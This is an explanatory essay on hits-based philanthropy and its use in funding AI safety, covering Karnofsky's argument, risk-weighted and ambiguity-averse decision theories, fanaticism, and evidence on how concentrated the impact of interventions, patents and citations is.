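# Hits-based giving and the funding of long shots in AI safety

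## What hits-based giving is and how it reached AI safety

Hits-based giving is a philanthropic strategy in which a funder backs many projects that will probably fail, because it expects a few "hits" to do enough good to justify all the failures. Holden Karnofsky set out the strategy for Open Philanthropy in *Hits-based giving* (2016). Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, applied it to several causes, including AI safety, when that field consisted of a few small institutes. It became the field's largest funder, and in November 2025, Forbes India reported, it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

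### The argument

Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He counted them as equally promising because they have the same expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For the long shot, the sum is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000, or 500 deaths prevented. A funder who ranks grants by this number alone is risk-neutral.

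The two grants in the example have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral funder would be indifferent between them. If the true chance of success were 5%, the long shot would have to prevent 10,000 deaths to match the other grant. Besides the arithmetic, then, the case for hits depends on the factual claim that very large payoffs exist and are common enough that looking for them does more good than funding the sure thing. Karnofsky gave reasons to expect this. He pointed to a few famous gifts, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution. He argued that philanthropists can support ideas at an earlier stage than governments or companies can, because they need neither a profit nor wide approval. He also drew an analogy with venture capital, where investors' returns depend on a small number of winners. He had not measured anything to support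 this expectation, and he said that a precise expected value is often impossible to calculate.

Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to funding work more than 90% likely to fail. He was describing the odds he would tolerate on a single grant and set no failure rate for the portfolio, but the forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get* turns this into a framework in which 90% of grants have zero impact. A portfolio made up only of grants this risky would have to be fairly large to make at least one success very likely. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is about 35% with ten grants and about 1.5% with forty.

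Karnofsky began with a very different kind of philanthropy, recommending charities whose programmes were already well studied. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to ordinary donors. Open Philanthropy began inside it as a project named GiveWell Labs. GiveWell's *Our Criteria for Top Charities* (2016) requires a recommended charity to run a programme that researchers have studied rigorously, ideally more than once. Few programmes qualify, and most of those concern health.

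GiveWell had already been weighing long shots for years, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. GiveWell (2011) compared VillageReach, a health-logistics charity with one successful pilot project, with SCI, which treats parasitic worms and had results from several countries. VillageReach might well fail to expand, but would do enormous good if it succeeded. A donation to SCI was less likely to achieve nothing, but also less likely to achieve something outsized. Years later, GiveWell removed SCI and three other deworming programmes from its top list. Its staff explained in *Changes to our top charity criteria and a new giving option* that they still estimated deworming to be highly cost-effective, but saw only a small chance of the large gains in later income that they hoped for. SCI, the safer choice in 2011, was now a long shot, at least by the new criteria. Deworming stayed eligible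 for money from a separate fund, which GiveWell recommends to donors who accept more uncertain and experimental grants.

Both organisations care about expected value, but they differ in whom they have to convince. GiveWell writes for donors who want to follow and check its reasoning. Karnofsky warned that Open Philanthropy's published explanations would often leave outsiders unsure whether a grant was wise, and that donors who did not already trust its staff might find too little there to start from.

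### Rules dropped and rules kept

Karnofsky decided which ordinary rules of careful giving to keep by asking whether each one would discourage the biggest hits imaginable, and he found that several would. He thought a funder should not insist on a high probability of success or demand strong evidence first, since evidence takes money and time to produce, and an idea that already has it has usually found other backers. He thought funders should learn what experts think without deferring to them, although he would take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed. He was also willing to enter controversies, make grants he could not fully justify in writing, and take advice from friends.

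Most of the rules Karnofsky kept concern people. The funder should know a field deeply, or build a relationship of trust with someone who does. Only a few people should make each decision, because a compromise among many tends to be defensible but is seldom extraordinary. In 2016 a grant formally needed approval from Karnofsky and Tuna, and he hoped in time to leave each cause largely to the staff member who knew it best. The funder should give money to strong leaders, with few or no conditions, which he thought better than paying unremarkable people to carry out the funder's own plan. As a check, the funder should also estimate the best and worst plausible outcomes, and find out which other funders had already looked at the idea, since they might have turned it down for good reasons.

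Karnofsky saw that a bad idea can fit his description of a future hit, with thin evidence, rejection by most people, and a small circle that finds it thrilling. He expected outsiders to see Open Philanthropy as overconfident and underinformed, and he granted a real risk that they would be right. He answered with a code of conduct that called for admitting doubt, studying the opposing case, and not deceiving or coercing anyone. These habits may well keep a funder honest, but they may not make it good at choosing what to fund, and he conceded that hits are rare and probably hard to predict.

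### What "risk" means here

People who discuss such grants use "risky" to mean that a grant will probably fail, that its odds are unknown, or that it could do harm. Karnofsky's pair of grants involves only the first kind of risk, because the odds are known exactly and the worst outcome is that $1 million is spent and achieves nothing.

Real grants do not come with known odds. EA Funds, a platform that runs several grantmaking funds, classes a grant as medium-risk when its evidence base is less solid but its path to impact is still fairly plausible. That label describes what the funder knows, and a project with little evidence behind it may still have excellent odds. Karnofsky's 2016 case for working on AI, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this uncertainty. He put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at no less than 10% "with moderate robustness",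 but the minimum he was ready to defend firmly, "with high robustness", was 1%.

A small chance of serious harm can cancel out a long shot's expected benefit. If the long shot also has a 1% chance of causing 50,000 deaths, its expected value falls from 500 lives to zero, even though it still fails harmlessly 89% of the time. Karnofsky thought that in AI "it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good." Publicity about the dangers could lead to exaggerated press coverage and then to premature regulation, and the prospect of regulation could turn AI researchers against the whole subject.

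### AI safety as a candidate

AI safety is the attempt to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes through misuse or accident. Around 2015, the field had nearly every feature that Karnofsky would soon describe. Coefficient Giving's brief 2015 survey, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (not Karnofsky's later essay of the same title), lists five organisations in the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had a budget of about $1 million. The other three were too new to have funding figures.

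Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group in Boston, to distribute among researchers. Its first call for proposals offered roughly $6 million and drew about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 in August 2015, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*, a grant page of Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. The applications show that researchers would have accepted more money, but not that their work would have made AI safer. The survey described it as hard to know in advance whether such research would reduce the risk. It also raised the concern that other people would do the most important work later, once the dangers were closer and easier to understand, making early efforts redundant.

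The stakes, however, were very large. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. The chance that a particular grant would help had to be much lower, because the technology had to arrive, the danger had to be real, the research had to bear on the systems that engineers eventually built, and nobody else could be about to do the same work anyway. In 2016, these were all matters of judgment. Karnofsky himself doubted that a catastrophic accident was likely overall, and thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away.

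For a long time his main reservation had been that nothing useful could be done so early. He changed his mind for two reasons. If the technology did come within 20 years, it would probably resemble existing AI closely enough for current research to matter. And even research that led nowhere would leave more people with the skills to work on the problem. A funder can be fairly confident that paying for research positions will produce researchers, which makes the bet look less wild, but it was still a long shot that a larger field would make the technology safer.

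Before making AI a major priority, Karnofsky and his colleagues requested conversations with 35 AI researchers outside their own circle and held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers they suspected of being sceptics declined to talk, so the sample probably under-represented sceptics. Karnofsky then made AI a major priority for 2016, describing the choice as "a risk worth taking" and explicitly tying it to hits-based giving.

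It was not obvious what to fund. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Open Philanthropy chose to fund academic research, new policy institutes and training for newcomers, and that it gave grantees considerable freedom. Many of those grantees disagreed about what the danger was. It was also unclear whether some policies would help or do harm. As late as 2020, Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the organisation's grants on AI governance, was asking whether tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

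### The funders

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has dominated philanthropic funding of AI safety. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its staff still described themselves and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the money and invited other donors to correct their blind spots. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early donor to MIRI, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has organised grant rounds since 2019 and gives mostly to reduce existential risk from AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for applicants and donors, describes the other two funders that matter most for long shots, both of them small. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded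 in 2023, makes its grants in public and relies on regrantors, individuals who each receive a budget to grant at their own discretion.

### Six premises

Karnofsky argued for some parts of his case and took others for granted. Put as separate claims, it needs the following.

1. Funders should maximise expected impact. Anyone who would rather save 400 people for certain than take a gamble worth 500 on average rejects this, and will not accept that Karnofsky's two grants are equally good.

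2. Impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of grants accounts for a large share of the total good. If every success were modest, no success could pay for nine failures.

3. Someone can pick projects better than chance. Giving a few well-informed people the power to decide makes sense only if their judgment about unproven ideas is better than other people's, and expertise in a subject does not guarantee that.

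4. A failed grant costs only the money. The example with 5,000 deaths assumes this, while Karnofsky's advice to consider the worst plausible case implies that it will sometimes be false.

5. Philanthropists are in a better position than others to take such bets. They may have more freedom than a government or a company. But what counts is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant, and that is small if another funder would have paid a year later.

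6. Funders can judge results well enough to correct course. A venture investor eventually finds out what a company sells for. A funder of AI safety may wait decades for a catastrophe that never comes, and still not know whether the grants had anything to do with it.

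## Expected value and attitudes to risk

The first premise, that funders should maximise expected impact, implies that Karnofsky's two grants are equally good. Few people treat their own money that way. Most people offered either $1 million for certain or a 50% chance of $2.1 million would take the certain million, although the gamble pays $50,000 more on average. This is sensible, because the second million matters much less to them than the first.

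Saved lives do not lose value like this, so the ordinary reason for turning down a gamble does not apply. The thousandth person a grant saves had as much to lose as the first, and it would be strange to care less about her because 999 others are already safe. Preventing 5,000 deaths is therefore ten times as good as preventing 500, which exactly makes up for a one-in-ten chance of success.

The people at risk may not object to the riskier grant either. Suppose both grants could help the same 5,000 people, and the safe one would save 500 of them, but nobody can tell in advance which 500. Each person then has a 10% chance of being saved under either grant. But the two grants usually help different people, so this argument supports risk neutrality only in special cases.

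The argument also has a gap, because counting every life equally determines how good each outcome is but not how to rank gambles between outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. She can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but Pettigrew thinks it is rational for her to choose the first. Diminishing value cannot explain that choice, because each new species is worth the same to her. Anyone who agrees with him about Sheila needs a further reason to deny that a philanthropist may choose the same way.

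### Limits even for a risk-neutral funder

Each additional life saved is worth as much as the first, but each additional dollar a funder spends does less good because the funder pays for the best projects first. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, imagines a donor with $200 and two charities. If every dollar does as much good as the last, a donor who maximises expected value gives everything to the better charity. That donor should split the money only if each extra dollar does less good, if each extra dollar raises the chance of success by less, or if gifts to one charity change how much the other can do.

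Large funders face diminishing returns that someone giving $200 rarely does. When AI safety consisted of a few small institutes, fifty times the money could not have bought fifty times as much good research. And if two projects are meant to produce the same result, the second success adds little to the first. Even a risk-neutral funder will therefore spread its money across projects.

Grants in a single field also tend to fail together. If engineers had ended up building something quite unlike the AI of 2016, much of the early safety research would have lost its value at once. This correlation does not change the portfolio's expected value, which is the sum of the expected values of the separate grants, but it matters a great deal to a funder who wants to avoid ending up with nothing.

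### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, makes it rational to mind. One way to compute an ordinary expected value is to start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak keeps this procedure but passes each probability through a function r, which represents the chooser's attitude to risk:

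REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the value of the worst outcome, u₂ is the value of the next worst, and so on, while p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂. The function r must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², good outcomes lose weight, and they lose proportionally more the less likely they are. An 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 and a 40% chance gets 0.16, as in one of Buchak's examples.

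For Karnofsky's long shot, the worst outcome is 0 and the chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is 0.1. Squaring that chance gives 0.01, so the grant is worth 0.01 × 5,000, or 50 deaths prevented, compared with 500 for the safe grant. To match the safe grant, the long shot would have to prevent 50,000 deaths, or 5 million if its chance of success were 1%. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. With 1.5 instead of 2, which is about where Pettigrew's "moderately" risk-averse people begin, Karnofsky's long shot is worth 158 deaths prevented.

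Under squaring, a gamble is worth as much as running it twice, independently, and keeping the worse result. The long shot succeeds on both runs only 1% of the time.

### What a portfolio repairs

Hits-based funders usually reply that they make many grants, so good and bad luck average out. This doesn't matter to a risk-neutral funder, for whom ten long shots are worth exactly ten times as much as one. Pooling does help risk-averse funders, but how much depends on whether the grants are independent. The table applies r(p) = p² to portfolios of Karnofsky's long shot. In the third row, the grants all depend on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, each grant has a 50% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail.

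| Portfolio | Chance of no hit | Expected deaths prevented | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long shot | 90% | 500 | 50 |
| Ten, independent | 35% | 5,000 | about 2,500 |
| Ten, sharing one assumption | 80% | 5,000 | about 820 |
| Ten, all succeeding or all failing | 90% | 5,000 | 500 |
| A hundred, independent | under 0.01% | 50,000 | about 41,600 |

To a risk-averse funder, a single long shot is worth a tenth as much as a safe grant. Ten independent long shots are worth about half as much as ten safe grants, and a hundred are worth 83% as much as a hundred safe ones. A risk-averse funder with enough independent bets therefore behaves almost like a risk-neutral one. But if all ten long shots succeed or fail together, they are still worth only a tenth as much as ten safe grants. The result is nearly as bad when the grants depend on the shared assumption, because adding more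 can never push the chance that they all fail below 80%.

Even independence between grants does less to reduce the risk of complete failure when hits are rarer. If each grant has a 1% chance of being a hit, a hundred grants will produce one hit on average. The probability of no hits is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The probability of exactly one is also about 37%, which leaves roughly 26% for two or more. To get the risk of complete failure below 5%, the funder would need to make 299 grants, which would take about fifteen years at twenty grants a year.

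The reasoning so far assumes that the 1% success rate is known. Suppose instead that the funder considers it equally likely that the true rate is 2% and that the whole approach is mistaken and the rate is zero. The average is still 1%, but the chance that a hundred grants produce no hit rises to about 57%, and it stays above 50% however many grants the funder makes. Making many grants evens out luck between them, but it doesn't correct a mistake that affects them all, such as a wrong theory of how AI will develop or a shared overestimate of the odds. It also doesn't remove the chance that a grant does harm.

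### Averse to which risk?

The calculations so far count only the deaths that the funder's own grants prevent. A funder could instead be cautious about how the whole world turns out, which can reverse the advice.

Buchak compares three programmes with the same expected value. One makes ordinary circumstances slightly better, as a health charity might. "Existential insurance" lowers the chance of a massively bad event, and an "existential lottery" ticket raises the chance of a massively good one. In her example, the disaster has a value of −100, normal life 0 and the bonanza 100, and each programme adds 1 to the world's expected value. If the disaster starts with a 10% probability and the bonanza with none, and r(p) = p², the health programme is worth 0.9, the lottery ticket 0.01 and the insurance 1.81. Someone who is averse to risk in the world as a whole should therefore prefer the insurance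 to both, even though it will very probably make no difference.

Most AI safety work is meant as insurance of this kind. If its expected value is close to that of the safe alternative, aversion to risk about how the world turns out is a reason to fund it. In that case, a funder who rejects it as "too risky" must have some other risk in mind.

The risk that donors want to avoid is usually that of making no difference themselves. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Evie, with $1,000 to give. She believes that preventing human extinction has the highest expected value, but the chance that her money would prevent it is perhaps one in a trillion trillion, so she is drawn to global health. Greaves told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that anyone who wants to be sure of making a difference should stay away from extinction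 risk, but that wanting this certainty is not what people normally mean by risk aversion.

Greaves and colleagues think that Evie's caution conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. They illustrate one conflict with a coin toss. If the donor does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A raises these to 20 and 10. Option B leaves heads at 10 and raises tails to slightly more than 20, say 22. B is better for the world, because it gives even odds of 10 or 22, while A gives even odds of 10 or 20. But A is certain to improve the world by 10, while B has an even chance of making no difference. A donor who is averse enough to making no difference will pick A, even though it is the worse prospect for everyone else.

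Cautious donors can also get a worse combined result than they would by taking risks. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. Each man prefers to be sure of having saved somebody, so both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do some harm, but the risky projects would have saved four without the harm. If several AI safety funders each insisted on a visible result of their own, they could end up with a similarly poor set of projects.

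These objections seem strong against a donor whose only aim is to do good, but weaker against one who also wants a meaningful life and would feel that a failed project had wasted their sacrifice. Greaves and colleagues grant that this motive is common, but doubt that it is coherent in people who look for meaning in being benevolent. One attempt to repair the view, *Better difference-making views*, proposes, among other changes, sorting the outcomes before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which side of the coin goes with which result. In the coin example, sorting from worst to best turns B's differences into 10 and 12, against 10 and 10 for A, so the donor rightly chooses B.

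### When nobody knows the odds

A funder might accept a known 10% chance and still dislike a guess of "somewhere around 10%". Economists call this dislike ambiguity aversion. Buchak describes a common way to model it, in which the chooser works out the expected value under the most pessimistic and the most optimistic probabilities and takes a weighted average:

value = (1 − α) × lowest expected value + α × highest expected value

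A funder with an α below 0.5 leans towards pessimism. If the long shot's chance of success could be anything from 1% to 19%, its expected value lies between 50 and 950 deaths prevented, and a funder with α = 0.25 values it at 275. That is 45% less than the 500 it would be worth at a 10% chance, the middle of the range.

Buchak shows that spreading money across more grants does not reduce ambiguity if the pessimistic estimates could all be right at once. Diversifying helps when the estimates constrain one another, for instance when one grant does well if a scientific theory is true and another if it is false. An ambiguity-averse funder of AI safety would therefore want projects that rest on opposing assumptions, such as ones that pay off only if powerful AI comes soon and others that need decades.

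Ambiguity aversion also favours proven charities most directly. In Buchak's comparison, risk-averse people prefer the insurance and risk-seekers prefer the lottery ticket, so only people who dislike unknown odds can rank the health programme first. On this analysis, a donor who distrusts AI safety because nobody can estimate the chances has a better argument than one who distrusts it because the chances are low. Even so, Greaves and colleagues point out that when donors each avoid ambiguity in their own contribution, the group can end up with a worse result, as happened with Rio and Renzo.

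### Risk aversion and extinction

Pettigrew argues that risk aversion about the world can count against preventing extinction, because a long future might be miserable, and anything that makes survival more likely also makes long miserable futures more likely. In his model, a long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a long miserable one has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the miserable one is as bad as the happy one is good. A donor can either lower or raise the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Lowering it has the higher expected value, by the equivalent of about a billion very happy years of life.

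Risk weighting reverses this result. With r(p) = p², the happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion. The miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight roughly doubles, to 2 in 10 million. It now outweighs the happy future by about 2,000 to 1, and the best donation is one that brings humanity to a peaceful end. In Pettigrew's model this holds for any exponent above 1.5.

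He adds that the donor's own attitude to risk may not matter. He imagines a climbing party roped together, in which five members would press on to the summit and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because someone making a choice that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak had earlier proposed a stricter rule, that someone deciding for another person should assume the most risk-averse reasonable attitude unless they know that the person's attitude is different.

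Either rule is hard to apply to the far future. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply from philosophers in London, points out that present choices affect who will exist and therefore which attitudes to risk there will be to respect. It adds that someone who fears a miserable future could work to prevent the misery without ending humanity. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* likewise argues that nobody has found an acceptable way to combine people's attitudes when the population depends on the choice. In the published version of his paper, Pettigrew presents the result as a challenge to longtermism, the view that securing a good long-run future is the most urgent priority, rather than as a case for hastening extinction.

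The challenge matters only when a grant's value depends on billions of years of future life. A funder who wants to stop an AI system from killing people alive today can leave those years out of the calculation, and Buchak's comparison of insurance with health programmes then still largely applies.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Anyone who accepts expected value without limit must accept that a large enough prize makes up for any probability, however small. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Hayden Wilkinson illustrates this with a charity whose project is probably physically impossible but would do enormous good if it worked. Fanaticism is the view that such a gamble can be better than any guaranteed amount of good. Critics object that the wildest promise on offer will then dominate every decision, and a funder that already accepts thin evidence and unpopular ideas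 seems especially exposed. Buchak's formula does not remove the problem. Under r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance needs a prize a trillion times the size of the sure thing, but some prize is still large enough.

Rejecting fanaticism also has counterintuitive implications. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Suppose someone starts with a sure good and repeatedly accepts a 1% cut in the chance of success in return for a prize ten times as large. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after a thousand of them the chance has fallen to about 1 in 23,000, and with enough further trades it falls as low as one likes. A reckless theory implies that one should make every trade. A timid theory implies that one should at some point refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny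 increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes that fanaticism is the least bad choice. He argues that people who reject it must decline attractive trades like the ones above, and must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. They may also have to let remote events decide what they do. If extra good counts for less as the world's total rises, the right choice today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though neither option affects them. People who reject fanaticism will also often fail to rank two gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more. Wilkinson's later *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the Egyptian argument against two critics. According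 to a forum *Summary* of his work, Christian Tarsney argues against anti-fanaticism but not for fanaticism, and thinks sceptics should leave some of these comparisons open.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek proposes that people may ignore outcomes that could happen only if theories they barely believe were true. He is trying to separate sensible long shots from absurd ones without relying on their odds. In one of his cases, a stranger offers to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension in exchange for pocket change. In the other, a warlord will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Both outcomes are extremely unlikely, but Kaczmarek would take only the warlord's offer, because snow in Los Angeles would fit his understanding of the world and magic would overturn it. His proposal does not obviously allow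 people to ignore AI catastrophe, since Karnofsky's forecast of transformative AI did not require new physics.

### Are 10% and 1% tiny?

One can justify acting on a 10% or 1% chance without a theory of fanaticism. People buy insurance against less likely events, and a patient with no better option will try a drug that works one time in a hundred. Someone may still refuse such gambles out of risk aversion, as Buchak allows, but that disagreement is about caution and doesn't involve the paradoxes of vast value.

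A grant's chance of success may not be its chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a research project has a 10% chance of producing a useful method. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives in time for the method to matter, a 10% chance that it would otherwise cause a catastrophe, and a 1% chance that this method makes the difference. These figures are invented but not outlandish. Multiplying them gives the grant a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so a funder who called it a 10% shot would be describing only the first step.

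Whether a chance of 1 in 100,000 is small enough to worry about depends partly on whether it is one donor's chance of making a difference or that of everyone working on the problem. Buchak asks whether giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. Evie's $1,000 has almost no chance of deciding humanity's fate, but the danger she wants to reduce may be quite likely, and everyone who works on it may together have a fair chance of reducing it. Greaves and colleagues note that a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities would excuse Evie only if she applied it to her own contribution and not to the danger itself. A funder that supplies much of a field's money is closer to the collective case. Its whole programme might lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point or more, which is large enough that the worry about fanaticism hardly applies.

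For a single grant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the more practical worry is that nobody can tell that chance from 1 in 10 million. The expected value would be a hundred times lower at 1 in 10 million, but the funder would probably have made the same optimistic case for the grant.

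## Whether a few grants produce most of the impact

Karnofsky assumes in his example that about one long shot in ten produces all the good. The second premise is that the impact of real grants is also heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of grants produces a large share of the total impact.

Heavy-tailed distributions vary greatly in how much of the total the top few per cent hold. Mathematicians usually call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially, and in some distributions that meet this definition, the top 1% holds only 1.3% of the total. Daniel and Todd's literature review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, therefore recommends asking how heavy a tail is and comparing the shares that the top few per cent hold.

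### Two families of distribution

In a Pareto distribution, the probability that a case is worth more than v is

P(V > v) = (m/v)^a

Here m is the smallest possible value, and a determines how quickly large values become rare. If a is greater than 1, the top fraction q of cases holds q^(1 − 1/a) of the total. With a = 1.16, the top 20% holds 80% of the total (the 80/20 rule), and the top 1% holds 53%.

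In a lognormal distribution, the natural logarithm of the value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A case one standard deviation above the median on that curve is worth 2.7 times the median at σ = 1 and 7.4 times the median at σ = 2. The top fraction q of cases holds Φ(σ − z) of the total value, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the point on that curve above which the fraction q lies (1.28 for the top tenth).

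| Distribution | Top fifth's share | Top tenth's share | Top hundredth's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 37% | 22% | 3% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 56% | 39% | 9% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 88% | 76% | 37% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 45% | 32% | 10% |
| Pareto, a = 1.16 | 80% | 73% | 53% |

Suppose a funder's long shots have lognormal impact and the same average impact as a safe grant. At σ = 1, 69% of them do worse than the safe grant, and the median one does 61% as much good. At σ = 2, 84% do worse, and the median one does 14% as much good. The larger σ is, the more grants in a sensible portfolio can do worse than the safe one. But concentration alone doesn't make a portfolio good, since a lottery concentrates its payouts more than any distribution in the table and its tickets are still a poor investment.

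Multiplying many independent factors together produces a lognormal distribution. People often argue from this that impact must be heavy-tailed, but how heavy the tail is depends on how much the factors vary. If five factors each have σ = 0.3, the top tenth of the resulting products holds 27% of the total. If each has σ = 0.9, the top tenth holds 77%. The factors must also vary from one grant to another. The chance that transformative AI arrives soon affects the value of many AI safety grants in the same way, so it does little to make some of them better than others.

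### Health programmes and charities

The best-known figures come from global health. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) used estimates for 108 health interventions from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a World Bank compendium. The interventions averted between 0.02 and 300 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) per $1,000, with a median of 5. DALYs count years lost to early death and years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. Ord calculated that if a funder spent the same amount on each intervention, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit. A lognormal distribution with σ of about 1.7 would give the top fifth the same share.

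The best intervention in this list is 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, but that ratio depends mostly on how bad the worst one is. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) instead compares the best 2.5% of interventions with the mean, which is what someone picking at random would get on average. In the larger datasets, which cover health, education, American social policy and climate change, the best 2.5% were roughly 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. If every intervention received the same funding, the best 2.5% would produce about 20% to 50% of the total benefit.

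These figures are rough, because the best 2.5% of a hundred interventions is only two or three, and one of the education datasets had only 41 interventions. Another, on British schools, showed little concentration, with the best 2.5% only 2.2 times as cost-effective as the mean. In the American data, about 70 of some 370 social programmes left people worse off, and a few of these did most of the harm.

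AidGrade's collection of studies of development programmes is a possible counterexample, because the effect sizes roughly follow a bell curve. 80,000 Hours replies that effect sizes leave out cost and treat curing a fifth of colds like curing a fifth of cancers. It expects that adjusting for cost and the importance of the outcome would produce a heavy tail, but it has not done the calculation. In the World Bank data, dividing benefits by costs does widen the spread, so some of the top interventions may rank highly because they are cheap.

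In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, the median global-health expert estimated that the best charity is about 100 times as cost-effective as an average one. The question did not specify whether "average" meant the mean or the median. In the World Bank data, the best intervention is 60 times as good as the median but only about 13 times as good as the mean. The wording could therefore explain much of the difference between the experts' answer and lower estimates.

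### Patents and citations

Inventions are a closer comparison for research grants than mosquito nets, because their value is hard to know at the start. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight datasets on the returns to inventions and innovations, and found that the top tenth captured 48% to 93% of the total. They concluded that people should not judge a technology programme badly for producing many economic failures, and should focus on the few big successes.

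*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) reports that the top tenth of 772 German patents held 88% of the value, although the sample included only patents whose owners had renewed them for the full term. Among the patents that six American research universities licensed, the top tenth earned about 92% of the royalties. The top tenth's share was lower for new drugs, at 48% to 55%, and start-ups fell between the drugs and the patents.

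A high failure rate alone does not explain this concentration. Scherer and colleagues started from earlier figures on research projects in 16 companies, where 57% met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those paid off, so 27% succeeded overall. They then simulated 156 firms whose chances at each step varied around these averages but whose potential profit was the same. The top tenth of firms received only 24% of the profits. To match the real data, potential profits probably have to differ greatly too. A field full of long shots could therefore still lack the very large hits that hits-based giving depends on.

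Citations are less concentrated than patent returns. Using a published model of scientific careers, Daniel and Todd estimate that the top 1% of scientists with long careers receive about 7% of all citations. In jobs of medium complexity, such as cooking, the top 1% of workers account for 3.7% of output.

Citations may also be a poor guide to how widely value varies. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) estimated a Pareto parameter of about 0.7 for the upper tail of financial returns to patents, and between 3 and 5 for the upper tail of patent citations. In a Pareto distribution with a parameter of 3, the top 1% holds only about 5% of the total.

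Patent returns and citation counts also fail to measure social value directly. A patent's returns leave out what everyone else gains from the invention. A paper may become famous because it came out a month before rival work, in which case its counterfactual impact is to make the result available a month earlier, however many citations it gets.

### From programmes to organisations and grants

Funders give money to organisations, which may differ less in cost-effectiveness than interventions do. 80,000 Hours guesses that competent charities running the same programme differ by a factor of about two. The gap could be much larger for complex projects in which every step has to succeed. Location matters too, since the death rate from malaria is about 50 times as high in Burkina Faso as in India. But an organisation that runs several programmes averages the good ones with the bad, and other funders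 may already have paid for the best opportunities. Childhood vaccination was among the most cost-effective interventions in the data, but the Gates Foundation and aid agencies now fund nearly all of it.

How concentrated the returns appear depends on the unit measured. Scherer and colleagues found the highest concentration among individual patents, which cover narrow pieces of technology. They suggested that returns were less concentrated among drugs partly because several patents often protect a single drug. Similarly, a grant for one experiment can fail completely, while a three-year grant to a whole institute pays for a mixture of results.

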